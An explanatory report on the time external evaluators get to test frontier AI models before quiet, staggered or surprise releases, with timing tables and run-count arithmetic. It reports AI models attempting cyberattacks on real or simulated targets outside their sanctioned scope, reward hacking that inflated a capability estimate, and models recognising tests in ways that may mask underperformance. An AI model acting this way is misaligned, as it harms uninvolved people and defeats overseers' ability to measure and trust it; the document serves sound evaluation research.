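# Giving external safety evaluators enough time before quiet or surprise AI model releases

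## Who tests models before release, and what counts as testing time

Pre-release safety testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers do most of the testing themselves. Since 2023, a few government institutes and independent organisations have also tested some of the models, usually because a developer chose to give them access, and often for only days.

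These outside bodies are the external evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, treats their work as a complement to internal testing, not a substitute, because a company's staff know their own system best while outsiders bring methods the staff may not have tried. Outsiders also have less to gain or lose from the result. How much they find depends heavily on how long they have and which version of the model they test, and the two are easy to confuse. A "two-week evaluation" can mean ten working days on the version customers later get or on a rather different one.

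### The main evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government's science and technology department. It has been building its testing team since November 2023. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists four areas of work. The institute tests whether people can misuse models for help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, whether models can act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, how they affect people and society (by manipulating beliefs, for instance), and how well a developer's safeguards hold up when someone tries to get round them.

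Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The name changed again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI, though most readers will still see "CAISI". The centre's remit is narrower than the British one. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

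Three independent organisations often appear in developers' reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how much a model can do without human help. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer or users do not share. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the group tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier models and pre-release checkpoints. SecureBio covers biology, with tools such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about virology laboratory work.

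### Access by permission

Most external evaluators have no general legal right of access to models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that companies often undertake external assessments voluntarily. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

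A developer can therefore leave an evaluator out. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to give UK AISI the model beforehand, although similar US organisations had it. This was the first Anthropic model that the institute had missed. A government may also delay an evaluator's access. After Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited *Politico*'s sources as saying that the White House had asked both firms to keep the new models from the British testers until US authorities had tested them. Neither firm had confirmed this when Kelly wrote.

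Most evaluators also cannot stop a release. UK AISI considers the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe, and presents them as a snapshot of abilities and weaknesses. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its six-week pilot at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the published terms lets Transluce hold back a launch. Governments have other powers, and in June 2026 the United States briefly put export restrictions on two Anthropic models. But that power belongs to the government as a whole and does not come with CAISI's testing agreements.

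An evaluator without a veto has influence mainly while the developer can still make changes. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) writes that a later review of Mythos 5.1 can still uncover problems, but that the institute missed the period in which Anthropic could fix safeguards before launch.

### From checkpoint to launch

Training a large model takes months, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so two checkpoints from the same month may behave quite differently even if their knowledge is similar. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions that answer any request, harmful or not. Testers want these because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered.

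The developer's own staff test first. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, they check whether the model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may repeat this process across many checkpoints.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave external evaluators of GPT-5 early checkpoints, some of its own results, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, which helps reveal whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Evaluators of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates, according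 to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

Once evaluators have access, they connect their test software, run it, and work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. Then they send the developer preliminary findings. METR had its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and preliminary findings on 14 November, according to the chronology in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen. Such findings really are preliminary, because explaining a strange result can take much longer than getting it. During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the exercise. The institute built simulated replicas of the test to investigate, and published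 *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) on 23 October.

The developer may then retrain the model, tighten the filters around it, dispute the finding or accept the risk. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's risk tests for its gpt-oss models, the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Developers that take findings more seriously make more changes, so the model they release is less like the one the evaluators tested.

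The last steps are the system card, which is the developer's report on its tests and safeguards, and the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misalignment. OpenAI regularly includes summaries of outside evaluations in its cards. Evaluators may publish longer reports, but under OpenAI's contracts the company reviews and approves them first.

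### Three windows

This sequence includes three different lengths of time. The *access window* runs from an evaluator's first access to a model until its release. The *working window* is the part of that period when the evaluator can run tests, excluding weekends, days spent waiting for credentials, and days when the connection fails or a usage limit blocks the work. The *final-version window* is the time the evaluator has with the version to be released, before its release.

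An invented calendar shows how far apart they can be. The month begins on a Thursday.

| Date | What happens | Version the evaluator has |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 1 | The developer sends credentials | Early checkpoint |
| Fri 2 | The evaluator repairs its test software and asks for a higher usage limit | Early checkpoint |
| Mon 5 to Fri 9 | The evaluator runs tests | Early checkpoint |
| Mon 12 to Fri 16 | The evaluator runs more tests and sends preliminary findings | Early checkpoint |
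| Sat 17 and Sun 18 | The developer completes a last round of training | Early checkpoint |
| Mon 19, 9 a.m. | The final version arrives; the evaluator repeats a few tests | Final version |
| Tue 20, 9 a.m. | The developer releases the model and its system card | Final version, now public |

The access window here is 19 days. The working window is eleven working days, ten of them on the early checkpoint, so the final-version window is one day. The developer writes in the system card, without lying, that an outside organisation tested the model for two weeks.

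Suppose instead that the developer had finished training a week sooner and handed over the final version on Monday the 12th. The first two windows would stay the same, and the third would grow to eight days, six of them working days. Postponing the launch to the 27th would have the same effect on the third window and also lengthen the other two. The developer would lose a week of training in the first case and a week of sales in the second.

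The effect of a short window for testing the final version depends on what the developer changed after the early checkpoint. If the developer only adjusted an outer filter, the findings about what the model can do probably still hold, but those about its safeguards may not. If the developer trained the model further, both are in doubt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a good deal even in that time, leaving evaluators with results for a version too different from the released one. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly prefers open-ended outside tests on models close to deployment or already deployed.

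Time spent testing earlier versions also counts, however. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public sees it. Allowing plenty of time to test the final version does not address those risks. Evaluators need early access to find problems in time and late access to check whether their findings still hold, and a single figure for "testing time" does not show which kind of access they had.

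The number of days is also only a proxy for effort. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they compare time frames, so a longer window means more expert hours. In practice, an evaluator with two launches in the same week may have to split its team, leaving fewer expert hours for each model in the same number of days.

### When the release date is unclear

All three windows end at release, but that point is harder to identify when a model comes out in stages, to only some users at first, or without an announced date, as many do.

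In a *quiet release*, the developer makes a model available without advance notice, under another name, or as a minor update or preview. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the most basic level of access, in which evaluators query the model and learn little about how it works, might suit a minor update. A developer could therefore justify giving evaluators less access by calling a large change "minor".

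A *staggered release* happens in stages, for example to selected partners first, then to paying customers, then to everyone. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and decided against general availability. Stages can also differ in what the model will do. Ticong reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, and Mythos 5.1 are two forms of one model, and that Mythos will help approved researchers with sensitive tasks that Fable refuses. An evaluator who finishes between two stages has tested the model before the later release but not before the earlier one. A record of testing time therefore needs a date for each stage, because the last stage matters for misuse by the general public and the first matters for a leak or misuse by a partner.

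### Notice and access

A *notice period* is the minimum time between telling evaluators about a planned release and the release itself, whether or not they can use the model in the meantime. Notice is different from access, which means letting evaluators test the model. If a rule requires a developer to inform an institute 14 days before launch, the institute has 14 days to prepare but may have no time to test.

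Advance notice has some value even without early access. OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it had to approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot. An evaluator with early warning can finish this paperwork, reserve staff and computing power, and prepare its software before access begins, so that these tasks don't use up testing time. But if access never follows, the evaluator has to wait for the public product. Charnock and colleagues explain that this is a poor substitute because the product's guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, its usage limits may keep samples too small for reliable statistics, and any danger the tests find has already reached users.

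Evaluators also sometimes get access to a model without being told when it will launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The dates followed METR's own assessment period rather than any company's launch schedule, which suits a study of risks inside companies. An evaluator that wants to influence a particular launch is worse off without a date, because it cannot tell whether it has time to spend the first week building a new test for the model or should run existing tests immediately.

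## How long an external evaluation takes, and what is lost when it is cut short

An external evaluation can take from a few days to a couple of months, depending largely on the results of the first tests. In 2024 UK AISI described three tiers of testing. In the light tier, software asks the questions and grades the answers. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check the results and write a report. If the light tests suggest that a model is more capable than its predecessors in a worrying area, the institute moves to standard tests, in which staff spend one to two weeks devising and running prompts and attacks for that model. If the jump in ability is large, the institute moves to a third tier, in which experts spend several weeks probing the model and may study whether people do a dangerous task better with its help.

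Each tier is prompted by the findings of the one before, so an evaluator needs the most time when the results are worrying. A developer that plans its launch around a two-week evaluation is in effect assuming that nothing surprising will come up. The figures are two years old, and UK AISI called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards. Better software has probably sped up some of the work since then, but the tasks have grown. In the institute's hardest cyber test of late 2026, a typical attempt by one model took more than 42 hours.

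An evaluation window is long enough if it fits every stage, including time for the developer to act on the findings. Some stages can begin before the evaluator has the model.

| Stage | Can it begin before the evaluator has the model? |
|---|---|
| Contract and secure set-up | Yes, nearly all of it |
| Choosing and adapting tests | Mostly; the last adjustments need the model |
| Elicitation | No |
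| Full runs | No |
| Reading transcripts | No |
| Checking anomalies | No, and it often requires more runs |
| Reporting | The evaluator can draft the structure and methods |
| The developer's response | No, and a changed model may need fresh tests |

### Before the model arrives

The contract covers confidentiality, security and what the evaluator may publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest shortening this stage by following a published standard, which leaves fewer terms to negotiate, and by appointing one person at the developer to coordinate. UK AISI, as an evaluator, also wants guarantees that the developer will not log its tests. Inside the institute, only people on a named list can see each project, and staff use code names for the company and the exercise.

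Setting up a test securely has become harder now that models can do damage during it. After several incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets in the middle of a cyber evaluation, UK AISI wanted to know before GPT-6 Astra's release whether that model would do the same. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the testers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so none of the model's actions reached a real computer. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A team without such a tool would have had to build an isolated network first or leave the question untested.

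Choosing the tests also takes thought. The most detailed public advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure, and only then pick a test. It also advises them to check that the test is not "saturated", meaning so easy for current models that it no longer separates them, and that its answers have not leaked into training data. The advice covers automated tests that others have already built, but not agent tasks, attacks on safeguards or studies with human participants, which generally take longer.

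UK AISI tries to do as much as possible in advance through what it calls preregistration. Before connecting the model, staff write, review and approve the experiments and even a draft report, including the kind of headline claim they expect to make. Only the final prompts and settings must be decided afterwards. Time pressure has also influenced which tests exist. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute's Mahmoud Ghanem explains that it committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. That seems sensible, but the network warns that automation draws evaluators towards abilities that are easy to mark automatically, which may not be the ones they care about.

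### With the model in hand

Elicitation comes next, and a hurried evaluator will be tempted to skimp on it. The International Network treats it as a series of experiments in which the evaluator changes the wording of a task or the amount of reasoning the model may do, records the effect and tries again. The evaluator has to use different questions for this than for the final score, or they end up tuning the model's set-up to the test questions. As a starting point, the network suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported result, which is only 20 to 30 questions on a 100-question test.

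An evaluation's result can depend heavily on its set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives much of its space to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps track of its work and retries failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information during a long task. Results also depend on the budget, which developers measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When UK AISI raised the budget in a cyber test from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at 100 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported a much weaker model.

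The full runs come next, but the network advises against launching them all at once. A small first batch will show whether the test software works and the results look plausible. It may also reveal that the evaluator has a degraded version of the model, perhaps because of a faulty configuration. Comparing a few early scores with the developer's own is an easy way to catch this.

The time for the full runs depends on simple arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, gives the model eight attempts at each, and allows 2 million tokens per attempt:

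100 × 8 × 2,000,000 = 1.6 billion tokens

If the developer's system handles 1 million tokens a minute for this evaluator, the runs take about 27 hours. At 100,000 tokens a minute, the same tests take 11 days with the same staff and model, which is why evaluators complain about shared, rate-limited access. An evaluator who discovers a bug after the full run can repeat it in about a day at the higher rate, but needs another 11 days at the lower rate, and most evaluation windows are too short for that.

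After an evaluation run produces scores, someone still has to read what the model did. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Once METR discounted those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Without that review, the evaluation would have overstated the model's capability, so cutting an evaluation short doesn't always make a model look less dangerous than it is.

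A reviewer who spent ten minutes reading each of the 800 attempts in the illustration, which is not long for 2 million tokens, would need 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. The International Network accepts that people cannot read everything at this scale and suggests using other language models to scan the transcripts for refusals or cheating. But humans then have to check a sample of what the scanners found, which also takes time.

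Checking anomalies is the hardest stage to schedule. A model may score low because it lacks an ability, because it refused, because a file was missing from the task, or because it treated the task as a possible test and performed below its ability. To find out which, the evaluator usually has to change something and rerun the affected part. This can be quick, but UK AISI published its explanation for Mythos 5 about three months after the test.

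The last two stages are the report and the developer's response. UK AISI counts quality checks and reporting back to the developer as part of the time it needs before a launch, so testing has to end some time before release day. A developer can adjust an outer filter fairly quickly, but retraining the model takes longer. If the findings arrive the evening before launch, the developer can do little except postpone, or release the model and fix it afterwards.

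### Rare behaviour and the number of runs

Some of the behaviour that worries evaluators happens only occasionally. Another illustration shows how many runs they may need to see it at all. Suppose a model does something harmful in a proportion *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs all look clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, that figure has to be 5% or less, which gives:

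*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a behaviour in 1% of runs, the answer is 299 runs. For one in 0.1% of runs it is 2,995. (A good shortcut is to divide three by the rate.) Smaller numbers of runs leave a large chance of missing it:

| Independent runs | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |
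| 800 | over 99% | 55% |
| 2,995 | over 99% | 95% |

At 2 million tokens each, 2,995 runs use about 6 billion tokens, which takes a little over four days at the higher rate in the earlier illustration and nearly six weeks at the lower one. If a model is used a million times a day, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of uses would occur about a thousand times a day.

The formula can overstate the chance of detecting a rare behaviour because runs are rarely independent. Attempts at the same task tend to go wrong in the same place, so eight attempts at each of 100 tasks may reveal far less than 800 independent runs would. Someone also has to notice the behaviour when it occurs. The formula can also understate the chance of detection, because skilled evaluators design situations that make the behaviour more likely. In the right scenario, a behaviour that normally occurs in 0.1% of runs may occur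 in 10% of them, but designing that scenario also takes time.

Cutting an evaluation short weakens negative findings more than positive ones. One successful attack, properly checked, establishes that a model can carry it out under those conditions, even if the evaluator had only an afternoon. The strength of a clean result depends on how many runs the evaluator had time to complete. After 299 independent runs without the behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of similar runs. After 50, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%.

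### What more time allows

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators rely on basic prompting, public benchmarks and tools they already have, and they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software around the model or repeat failed runs. Longer windows, such as the 20 business days in the EU code, let them do this work and repeat tests often enough for reliable statistics. The extra time takes up more of the developer's staff hours and may delay the launch.

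They also argue that extra information is worth less in a short window, because an evaluator with five days will not get through a thick file of technical documents. Deeper access to the model can partly make up for the lack of time. If the evaluator can see the probabilities the model assigned to its possible next words, as well as the words it chose, it needs fewer samples for the same precision. But deeper access usually takes longer to use, so they don't think access and time are simply interchangeable.

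Charnock and colleagues based their argument on a review of developers' and evaluators' reports, the research literature and conversations with experts. They did not run an experiment that gave teams different amounts of time and counted what each team found, and nobody else seems to have published one. A study of the effect of time would not be hard to design. An evaluator could record its conclusions on days 3, 10 and 20 of a long evaluation and compare them later, ideally across several models. The nearest evidence is the cyber test in which UK AISI increased the token budget, but that test measured the effect of more computation, not more days.

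The three-week threshold is a judgement, and UK AISI was somewhat more optimistic in its tiers, expecting to fit tailored elicitation and new attack strategies into one to two weeks. Preparation may explain the difference. UK AISI has a large team and approves its experiments before the model arrives, whereas a smaller group might spend its first week on work that the institute has already done. The number of days an evaluator needs after getting access depends on how much it prepared beforehand, which is hard to tell from a system card.

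### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Evaluators can discover some problems only once they have the model, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's written reasoning very often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

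This undermines the kind of testing Apollo does, which gives a model a chance to deceive or sabotage and records whether it does. If the model has worked out that the scenario is artificial, it may behave well because it is trustworthy or only because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These would have taken significant time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to the system card, the testing should therefore not be taken as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

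Apollo had access to the model for 12 days. Since it already had the tests, that might have been plenty for a model that took the scenarios at face value. But Apollo could find out whether this model did only by starting work, so it could not know in advance how much time it needed. A few more weeks might not have settled the question either. According to the International Network, measuring awareness that a model does not put into words is still an open research problem, so a model that said less about being tested would not necessarily have been less suspicious.

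Apollo did publish a result in a somewhat similar case. According to OpenAI, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a scenario indicating that high scores might lead the developer to remove knowledge from the model or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, which gave readers good reason to be careful with the reassuring result. For Opus 4.6, Apollo evidently thought that publishing a result with a caveat like this would not be enough.

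### A test that took five months to build

A longer window does not help much if the tests are too easy. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The exercise has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The test could still measure some improvement, but not for long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes UK AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Newer models have since beaten the projections again.

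The institute therefore built harder cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The hardest, Zero Energy, is the subject of UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers left no deliberate route in. They worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a model starts with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. It is told to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines and is given no hints.

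Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute needed five months to design, build and secure the range. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the range to last much longer. Five months is slightly more than the doubling time estimated in February, so by the time a team has built a test for the next generation of models, it may already need one for the generation after.

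Five months of construction would not fit in any plausible pre-release window. UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, between 10 and 13 November, only because the range was already built. Even then, it needed a high token rate limit. Zorz gives the median run as 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, or about 79,000 tokens a minute. Twelve such runs would take nearly eight days one after another, so some must have overlapped. Running all 12 together would use about 950,000 tokens a minute, close to the higher rate in the earlier illustration. At the lower rate, the institute could have run only one at a time and would have finished about six. Money was less of an obstacle. At a median of $168 a run, the 12 runs cost roughly $2,000 in model usage.

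However, UK AISI disclosed a flaw in this result. The range's router was misconfigured, which let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had to defeat the internal defences, and did so through a good deal of original research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. But the runs don't establish that they could have got in from outside, which weakens the claim that they can break into a hardened company from scratch. If all three models had the same advantage, the comparison between them still holds, including GPT-5.6 Sol's failure.

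Correcting such an error means repairing the range and repeating the runs. With GPT-6.2 Astra, that could take a couple of days on a fast connection. GPT-6 Astra was slower. Its median run took 42.6 hours, which would use nearly half of a four-day window even if all the runs were done in parallel. An evaluator that finds a mistake on the final afternoon can only publish the result with the mistake or withhold it.

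The test also differed from real conditions in other ways. The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders, and one standard Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation. These conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. But the institute thought that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. A solved range also cannot show how much further a model could have gone. It set a minimum for these models' abilities, which the institute considered enough to support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both.

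### Working in a short window

The network leaves open which tests an evaluator should run first if it gets a week and needs a month. One of its members, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, has tried to answer this, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice. The institute advises evaluators to work out which decision the tests will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and run deeper ones only where the light tests find something.

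Prioritizing tests that could change the developer's decisions can drastically reorder a test plan. Suppose a developer has already decided to launch with its strictest safeguards against biological misuse. Another test of how much biology the model knows can hardly change that decision. A test of whether the safeguards hold could lead the developer to repair them, so it should go first. If the developer has not yet decided whether it needs those safeguards, the knowledge test should go first. The evaluator can ask the developer which case applies, preferably before the testing window opens.

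Not all of the light tests need to run to the end. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This works well for average scores but less well for rare behaviour, because the estimate can look stable after a string of clean runs long before the 299th.

The report should then state what the evaluator did not do. OpenAI proposes that every report identify the claim it supports, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for reward hacking and similar problems. If performance was still improving when the budget ran out, the report should call the result a lower bound. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders describe its models, but these are reasonable demands, and they would expose a thin evaluation by anyone. The list has one odd gap. It asks for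 the running time of the tests but not for the dates of access, or for whether the version tested was the version released. An evaluator should add both. For a hurried job, the key paragraph might read like this invented one:

> We had an early checkpoint for five working days and did not test the released version. We gave the model 10 million tokens per attempt, and its scores were still rising at that limit, so they are a lower bound. We did not test its safeguards, and we read 60 of the 800 transcripts.

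An evaluator can disclose which tests it left out without publishing dangerous details. For example, it can say that it skipped a pathogen test without printing the questions.

Sometimes the honest course is to give no verdict, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6. Evaluators can test whether a verdict is justified by asking if any result they could have obtained in the time would have changed their minds. If a clean result was likely whether or not the model was dangerous, it is weak evidence that the model is safe. The system card should say that the evaluator gave no verdict and why, because a reader who sees only that an organisation "tested" the model will assume that it passed.

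Evaluators can continue their work after launch. UK AISI finished its runs on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December, about two weeks after the model came out. Findings that arrive after release cannot prevent the first misuse, but the developer can still tighten a filter, restrict a feature or withdraw the model. Before release, the evaluator should agree with the developer that it will keep access to the same version, with safeguards switched off where the tests need that, instead of having to rely on the public product.

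## How many days evaluators have been given

Documented pre-release evaluations of major models have lasted from three working days to about four weeks, with most taking roughly a week. The table lists cases where a developer or evaluator has published a date or a duration. The count from first access to release includes the first day of access but not release day. Business days are Mondays to Fridays, with no adjustment for public holidays. A dash means the information is missing from the source.

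| Model | Evaluator | First access | End of testing | Release | First access to release | Testing time as reported | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 Sep 2024 | 9 Sep | 12 Sep 2024 | 9 days (7 business) | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | Feb 2025 | – | Mostly one week | – |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | – | – | 27 Feb 2025 | – | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
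| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | – | 16 Apr 2025 | – | 15 days, or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 Jul 2025 | 1 Aug (preliminary results) | 7 Aug 2025 | 28 days (20 business) | Three weeks | Checkpoint at first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 Sep 2025 | – | 29 Sep 2025 | 7 days (5 business) | Under a week | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 Nov 2025 | 14 Nov (preliminary report) | 19 Nov 2025 | 15 days (11 business) | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then final |
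| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 Nov 2025 (start of testing) | 20 or 21 Nov | 24 Nov 2025 | 11 days (7 business) | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | – | 24 Nov 2025 | – | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | – | 5 Feb 2026 | – | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | – | 5 Feb 2026 | – | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 Jan 2026 | – | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 days (8 business) | – | Two checkpoints |
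| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 Apr 2026 | 9 Apr | Apr 2026 | – | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

Some rows are more reliable than others. Most began as entries in a compilation by miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the originals. The testing times for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and one of the two figures for o3 match OpenAI's system cards, and the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match METR's own log. The o1-preview dates, the exact GPT-5 dates, the SecureBio dates and nearly all the Anthropic figures come only from miclchen's quotations of system cards and evaluators' reports.

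The length of an evaluator's access can overstate how long it spent testing. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, 12 days before launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than that, which may be relevant to its decision to give no verdict on the model. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards.

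The table stops in April 2026 and has no rows for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4. UK AISI ran its hardest cyber test on GPT-6.2 Astra over four working days, from Tuesday 10 to Friday 13 November 2026, but may have had the model for longer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations, including a report on Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the day that model came out. METR evidently had access before launch, but the list gives only publication dates.

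### Counting the days for GPT-5

GPT-5 has the longest window in the table, but its length depends on where the counting starts and stops. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, 22 days later. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 28 days after METR received that checkpoint.

The access window was therefore 28 calendar days. To get the business days, take the Thursday and Friday of the first week, then three full weeks up to 1 August:

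2 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 17 business days to preliminary results

Monday to Wednesday of the launch week add three more, for a total of 20, which is also the figure in the EU's code of practice for most evaluations. The total is an upper limit because miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access until release day. Leaving out the day the checkpoint arrived would make it 19.

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says METR's work took three weeks, which roughly matches the 22 days from first access to preliminary results. So "three weeks", "four weeks", "17 business days" and "20 business days" are all defensible descriptions of the same evaluation. The 17 business days are the most useful figure for judging whether METR had time to do its tests, while the last three business days matter more for whether OpenAI had time to respond.

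Other evaluators of GPT-5 had less time. The security research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the model's safeguards. Two outside teams had two weeks to look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that hijack a model when it reads them. OpenAI also gave 19 people with biology doctorates ten days to find ways around its protections against biological misuse, and they worked about 380 hours in total. The biologists had only three more days than FAR.AI but worked nearly five times as many hours, so the number of days is a poor measure of effort here.

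It is less clear how long SecureBio had. OpenAI labels one of the versions SecureBio tested "July 13" and the helpful-only version "July 26". If those labels are dates, SecureBio had the helpful-only version for at most 12 days before launch, or eight business days. The checkpoint METR received on 10 July would also be older than either version. OpenAI also gave CAISI and UK AISI early access, but the card has no dates for them.

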